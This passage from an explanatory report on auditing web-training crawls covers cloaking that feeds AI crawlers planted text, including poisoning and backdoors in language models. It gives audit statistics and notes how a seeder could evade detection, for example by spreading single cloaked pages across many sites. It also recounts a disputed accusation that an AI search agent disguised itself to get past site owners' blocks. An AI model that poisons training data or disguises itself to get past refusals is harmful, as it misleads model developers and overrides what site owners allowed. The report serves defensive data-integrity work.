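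A developer who buys or downloads someone else's crawl may receive only extracted text. The developer can compare that text with a fresh copy of the page but can't fetch the page again as the original crawler, so the company that ran the crawl is better placed to do the check.

Even with good filters, a training crawl still needs to be checked. Zhang and colleagues ran code from Poison Fountain through a published cleaning process for programming data. The process kept 93.6 per cent of the documents, compared with 95.0 per cent for ordinary GitHub code, although 66.5 per cent of the Poison Fountain documents contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic.

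### Which pages to check

Running the filters before the second fetches makes sense, because a page that won't enter the training set can't affect the model. In the test by Graf and colleagues, only 7.2 per cent of pages with comments passed the filters in their original form. If filtering cut a billion crawled pages to 70 million, the same number of second fetches would cover a share about 14 times as large. The discarded pages are still useful later as further evidence about a domain already under suspicion.

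The auditor needs a random sample to estimate how common cloaking is, and a targeted sample, which is more likely to find it. The targeted sample should favour the obscure subjects and small languages where a few pages could have the most influence. Tips also help, as the Reddit posts did with the tarpits, although a secretive seeder would prompt few.

A change of ownership is another useful sign. When Carlini and colleagues looked for cases of split-view poisoning, they searched for domains that had both changed hands and begun serving different images. Changed images alone would have been little use as a clue, because 4.1 million of the 5.6 million domains in LAION-400M had at least one modified image within about five months of the dataset's release.

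In the smaller Conceptual Captions dataset, only one domain hosting more than ten images showed both signs. Its new owner, a domain speculator, returned an advertisement in place of every image. An exact comparison of the files flagged two more domains, both false alarms. Their registrations had lapsed but their owners hadn't changed, and the images had only been saved again in another form. A check of web pages could likewise look for a recent change of owner before examining changed text.

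### Fetching the pages again

The second fetch should follow the first as soon as possible. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues downloaded the Conceptual Captions images again and compared them with the originals from 2018. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million were identical to the originals. Text pages may change at a different rate, but a comparison made years later will turn up many differences unrelated to cloaking.

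The operator should fetch each page once as the declared crawler and once, preferably twice, without identifying itself as the crawler. Comparing the two unidentified copies lets the operator distinguish changes to the page over time from differences in what the site serves to different visitors.

| New crawler copy and stored copy | New crawler copy and disguised copy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
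| Same | Same | No sign of cloaking |
| Different | Same | The page has changed, or the site has stopped cloaking |
| Same | Different | The site treats the crawler differently |
| Different | Different | The page changes often, or the site both changed and treats the crawler differently |

A seeder could exploit the second row by showing the planted text to the crawler only once, so that the page appears to have changed. An archived copy from about the same date can help, because the archive's crawler would probably have captured a real update too.

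The disguised fetch should come from an address with no connection to the operator. It should use an ordinary browser, because sites can recognize simple download programs by their encryption fingerprints.

Large disguised crawls are hard to keep anonymous. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025) describes how Cloudflare used machine learning and network signals to link traffic under a browser's name to Perplexity, an AI search company. Cloudflare's systems scored all the hidden traffic as automated, and the traffic failed the checks that Cloudflare uses to tell people from bots. Perplexity disputes that most of this traffic was its own. Even so, an auditor should expect many block pages and count them as failed comparisons, not as the version people see.

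An operator can also measure how often its check misses cloaking. It could set up a few sites that send its crawler an altered article, add them to the crawl without telling the people who run the check, and see how many of the sites they find. It would have to keep these test pages out of the training data. Chen and colleagues did something similar to test AI search products. They put unguessable codes in their pages and ran the same tests on two servers, one behind Cloudflare and one that visitors reached directly, to see whether Cloudflare affected the results.

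### How many pages to fetch

Suppose a set of a billion pages contains 250 cloaked ones, the number that was enough for a simple backdoor in experiments by Souly and colleagues. An auditor refetches a random 1 per cent of the pages, or 10 million.

Each of the 250 cloaked pages has a 1 per cent chance of being in the sample, so the auditor will reach 2.5 of them on average. The probability of missing all 250 is 0.99^250, or about 8 per cent, so the probability of reaching at least one is about 92 per cent.

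The comparison can miss a cloaked page that the auditor reaches. At the 82 per cent detection rate of Invernizzi and colleagues, the auditor would flag about two cloaked pages, and the chance of flagging at least one falls to 87 per cent. At their false-alarm rate of 0.9 per cent, the auditor would also flag about 90,000 honest pages. A person who spent one minute on each flagged page would need 1,500 hours to find the two cloaked ones.

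A sample with no confirmed cases also doesn't show that the whole crawl is free of cloaking. Even with perfect detection, finding none in 10 million pages only justifies 95 per cent confidence that the full billion contain fewer than about 300 cloaked pages, so the auditor couldn't rule out 250.

These figures are probably optimistic, because the error rates come from fetching each address 33 times and from shops that swapped whole pages. Fetching 10 million pages 33 times each would take 330 million fetches. An auditor who has only two or three copies of each page, or who is looking for a seeder who alters one sentence, should expect higher error rates.

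### Checking domains instead of single pages

Suppose the billion pages come from 10 million domains, an average of 100 pages each. With roughly the same number of fetches, the auditor could instead check one random page per domain, then five more on every domain where that page was flagged, and treat the domain as suspicious if at least three of those five are flagged too.

The initial check would flag about 90,000 honest domains, and the follow-up would add about 450,000 fetches. If every error were independent, an honest domain would have about a 7 in a million chance of getting three or more further flags, so on average fewer than one of the 90,000 would remain.

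The benefit depends on how the seeder has spread the pages. The table compares two cases at the 82 per cent detection rate, counting one fetch per page checked.

| | Random 1% of pages | One page per domain, then five more |
|---|---|---|
| Pages fetched | 10 million | About 10.45 million |
| Honest cases left to review | About 90,000 pages | Fewer than one domain |
| Seeder has 25 domains with ten pages each, all cloaked | About 2 pages flagged | About 20 of the 25 domains found |
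| Seeder has one cloaked page on each of 250 ordinary domains | About 2 pages flagged | About 2 pages flagged, then probably cleared |

The initial check is certain to land on a cloaked page at each of 25 fully cloaked domains, but it does no better than the random sample when each domain has only one cloaked page. Even when it finds that page, the other five pages in the follow-up are not cloaked, so the auditor dismisses the real case as a false alarm. A hacker who alters one page on each of many respectable sites would escape detection this way. An auditor should keep a list of single flagged pages and look for the same claims or unusual wording on other domains.

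A seeder might instead use 250 domains with a single page each. The initial check would flag about 205 of them, but they would have no other pages to fetch. Grouping the flagged domains by IP address, hosting company or registration date may show what they have in common. Neighbouring IP addresses worked well for Wang and Ma, although large hosting companies put thousands of unrelated sites at one address.

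### Where the sums go wrong

The most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. If a site asks every unfamiliar visitor to log in, sends AI crawlers Markdown, or blocks cloud servers, the comparison will wrongly flag all six of its pages. The refusals in Zhang's study were clustered on a few sites in this way.

If only a tenth of the 90,000 false alarms had a cause that affected the whole site, about 9,000 honest domains would still be flagged after the follow-up test. If all of them did, all 90,000 would remain. The follow-up should change something about the visits, such as the network, browser or country they come from, because fetching more pages in the same way can't remove these false alarms.

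Many of the remaining cases would probably share a few causes, so a reviewer could handle them in groups. For example, thousands of sites may use the same block page, and once someone has identified it, a program can recognise the other copies by their text.

Misses also cluster by site. If a seeder adds one false sentence to each article and the comparison ignores changes that small, it will miss all six pages. It will also miss all six if the site recognises the disguised crawl. The figure of 20 domains out of 25 doesn't account for this, because it assumes that each page gives the auditor an independent chance of finding the cloaking.

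### What to do with a flagged page

An honest shop can lose most of its customers if a search engine wrongly removes it, but wrongly dropping a page from a training set does the owner much less harm. Dropping all 90,000 falsely flagged pages would remove 0.009 per cent of the billion pages. Even checking every page and dropping all those flagged would remove only about 0.9 per cent of the honest ones. A developer can therefore drop doubtful pages without reviewing each one, provided it doesn't publicly accuse anybody on the same evidence.

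If a developer removes flagged pages automatically, pages that vary by country, change often or sit behind strict bot protection would be more likely to be removed. The developer should check which languages, regions and kinds of site lose the most pages.

Dropping only the flagged pages from a 1 per cent sample would barely protect the model, since about 248 of the 250 cloaked pages would remain. The sample is useful for finding a site that deserves a closer look. There are then three ways to act:

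- Drop the page. This suits a single odd difference on a domain where other pages match.
- Drop the domain. This suits a site where several pages contain claims meant only for the crawler, because the auditor can no longer assume that the rest are what people see.
- Use the version people see. This keeps an honest article whose owner has been hacked, and gives the seeder nothing.

A site that refuses AI training may send the crawler a notice in place of the article. If the developer replaces the notice with the copy it fetched in disguise and trains on that copy, it has used the check to get around the refusal. It should use the copy only for comparison unless the site has clearly allowed training.

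Before dropping a whole domain, the auditor should consider whether someone broke into it, and contact the owner if so. The operator should also check earlier crawls, because a site that is cloaking today may already have text in datasets that other people have downloaded.

### The dispute over undeclared crawling

A disguised crawl is deliberately deceptive, and site owners have complained about AI companies doing something similar. On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of hiding its identity to reach pages whose owners had refused it. Customers had told Cloudflare that Perplexity could still get their content after they barred its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them by name.

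Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all crawlers from them in robots.txt and added rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity about the domains, Perplexity described their content in detail. Cloudflare reported that, once the declared crawler was blocked, Perplexity switched to a user agent for Chrome on a Mac and to IP addresses outside its published ranges. Cloudflare estimated this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from Perplexity's declared crawlers.

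Perplexity rejected the charge in *Agents or Bots?* (2025). The company argued that it wasn't crawling, because its software opens a page to answer a user's question and doesn't store the page or train on it. It also accused Cloudflare of confusing its traffic with that of BrowserBase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase.

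If that is right, Cloudflare greatly overstated the amount of hidden traffic. But the reply didn't explain how Perplexity had described pages on domains that barred it, and Perplexity's occasional use of BrowserBase might explain it. Cloudflare also ran the test on its own sites and analyzed the traffic itself. It sells bot management, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, as iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion* pointed out.

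Perplexity's claim that it fetches pages for users doesn't settle whether it may hide its name. A company could identify its assistant and still argue that robots.txt doesn't apply to it, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT-User. The dispute was also about fetching pages to answer users' questions, so it isn't evidence that any company collects training data in disguise.

### Which crawlers obey robots.txt

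The best evidence on declared training crawlers is fairly reassuring. Liu and colleagues set up two sites, one whose robots.txt file barred all crawlers and another whose file barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed, including those of Apple, Amazon and Meta. Bytespider read the file but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it.

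Software that fetches pages for users did worse. When the researchers asked AI assistants to open their sites, the fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's product obeyed the file. But of 23 services that supplied pages to other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, only one read the file and followed it correctly, and 20 never requested it.

In August 2025 Cloudflare found that ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped when the file barred it. OpenAI's practice for user requests appears to have changed since then. In tests that began in September 2026, Chen and colleagues never saw ChatGPT-User request the file. Anthropic's equivalent had requested it within the hour before 99.9 per cent of its page requests.

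xAI's fetcher never visibly asked for robots.txt either, and used browser names from more than a thousand networks. In a manual check of 100 of its requests, only 38 came from hosting companies. The researchers' robots.txt allowed every crawler, so they measured whether each fetcher read the rules and not whether it would break a ban. A fetcher that doesn't read the file can only obey it by accident.

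Other studies suggest that compliance varies with the request. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers tried four versions of robots.txt on their institution's sites, from almost no restrictions to a complete ban for some bots. Scrapers followed some instructions more than others. A study summarised in *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some of the violations to impostors.

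These experiments identify crawlers mainly by their names and addresses, so a company that crawled for training under a browser's name would look like an ordinary visitor or an unknown bot. The results are good evidence about declared crawlers but provide almost no evidence about disguised ones.

### Can a disguised check be fair?

Cloudflare's good practices for crawlers include using an honest name, publishing a list of addresses or signing requests, running a separate bot for each purpose, and avoiding stealth tactics. A disguised check breaks at least the rule about honest names. A site owner who sees it in the logs can't tell it from the traffic Cloudflare complained about, and has every right to block it.

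The argument for an undeclared check is that a declared one can't work, because a cloaking site would recognise it and send the crawler's version again. Researchers who studied search cloaking disguised their visits for the same reason. A check also needs far fewer pages than a crawl, and it can skip any site that has refused the crawler. The second limit matters more, because if the owner has already let the declared crawler fetch a page, the check takes nothing that the owner has withheld from the company.

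An operator could reduce the remaining harm by visiting slowly, deleting the copies it fetched in disguise after the comparison, and saying publicly that it makes such checks. It could also publish the addresses once it had stopped using them, so that owners could identify the visits in old logs. Site owners would have to trust the operator to keep to these limits, and an operator that wants their trust may prefer to get the second copy from someone else.

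### Getting the second copy from someone else

An independent archive may already have a copy of the page from around the date of the crawl, which avoids the problem of pages that have changed since. But an archive's crawler usually identifies itself, so a seeder can choose to show it the planted text too, and the archived copy will then match the crawled one. Archives also have gaps. According to *terms.txt* (2026), robots.txt can't distinguish commercial training crawlers from archive or research crawlers, so publishers who object to one often block the other.

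Two AI developers could compare what their crawlers received at the same addresses. They wouldn't need to disguise their crawlers, and they could exchange short summaries such as simhashes instead of the pages themselves. This would expose a site that planted text only for GPTBot, but not one that sent the same planted text to both GPTBot and ClaudeBot. Rival companies might also be unwilling to reveal which pages they collect.

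Volunteers' browsers give the most reliable copy of what people see, as Cloaker Catcher showed for search. Because the visits are real, a seeder can fool this check only by showing the planted text to people. The main difficulty is coverage. A seeded page may have no human visitors, so volunteers would have to open addresses chosen by the auditor. That would be practical for a few thousand flagged pages but not for 10 million. Volunteers would also need protection from dangerous pages and from sending private text to the auditor.

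A sensible compromise might be to check the large sample using archives and partners, make disguised fetches only for the pages this leaves in doubt, and ask volunteers to check any that remain suspicious.

### Defences for published datasets

Some of the defences that Carlini and colleagues proposed against their own attacks also help with cloaking. For image datasets that consist of web addresses, they recommended publishing a cryptographic hash (a kind of checksum) of each image, so that anyone who downloads the image later can discard it if it has changed. After they contacted the maintainers of ten datasets, six of the datasets added these hashes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them.

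Few people may want to use a strict hash check, which would keep only a third of the original images in Conceptual Captions. LAION-400M's developers made their hashes optional because many users would rather have a more accurate model than a more secure one. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can alter an image so that it still passes. Three datasets released after the researchers first published their results still had no hashes.

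The researchers suggested copying Wikipedia articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when to make an edit. If the copying took 24 hours and volunteers needed 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, about 89.5 per cent of articles would be safe from a randomly timed edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. The researchers estimated that this would raise the share of bad edits undone in time from 50 to 90 per cent. Neither method works well for articles and small-language editions that few people watch.

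| Defence | What it stops | Effect on cloaking |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of each file | Files that change after the dataset's release | Helps only if whoever made the hash saw the honest version |
| Random timing | Edits made just before a copy | None, because the site can cloak at any time |
| Holding copies for review | Edits that volunteers later undo | None for pages that no volunteer can see |
| Trusting only claims that many sites repeat | Claims planted on a few sites | Some, but a seeder can use more sites |
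| Public records of what a dataset contains | Different users receiving different datasets | Could help outsiders to compare copies |

Carlini and colleagues considered Common Crawl a harder problem because it has no trusted original and no editor to catch bad changes. They suggested that developers might trust a caption only if it appears on many different sites. Applied to text, this rule would force anyone planting text to publish it more widely, but it would also remove true facts that only one site reports. Such facts are most common on obscure subjects, where planted text probably also has the most effect.

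Their proposal for public records could be extended to check for cloaking. They wanted dataset maintainers to publish a log of addresses, captions and hashes so that everyone could confirm they had received the same data. If the operator of a training crawler published a simhash and a date for each stored page, an outsider could compare each simhash with that of a copy people see, without the operator releasing any articles. The outsider would need to use the same extraction software, and a simhash would miss an altered sentence. Seeders could also use the log to find out which of their pages the crawler had collected, but it would still give outsiders a way to check crawlers other than CCBot.

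### What AI developers have disclosed

Of the accounts discussed here, the Olmo 3 developers' is the fullest description of preparing web text. It covers extraction, filtering and the removal of duplicates, but doesn't explain how to detect cloaking. OpenAI and Anthropic tell site owners how to recognise and refuse their crawlers, but this guidance doesn't explain how the companies check what those crawlers receive.

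This is little evidence of what developers do in private. A company that re-fetches pages in disguise has good reason to keep the details secret, since a seeder could use them to recognise the visits. It has less reason to hide that it makes such checks, how many pages it compares or how many it drops. That information would let outsiders judge how well the company protects its training data without revealing how to evade the check.
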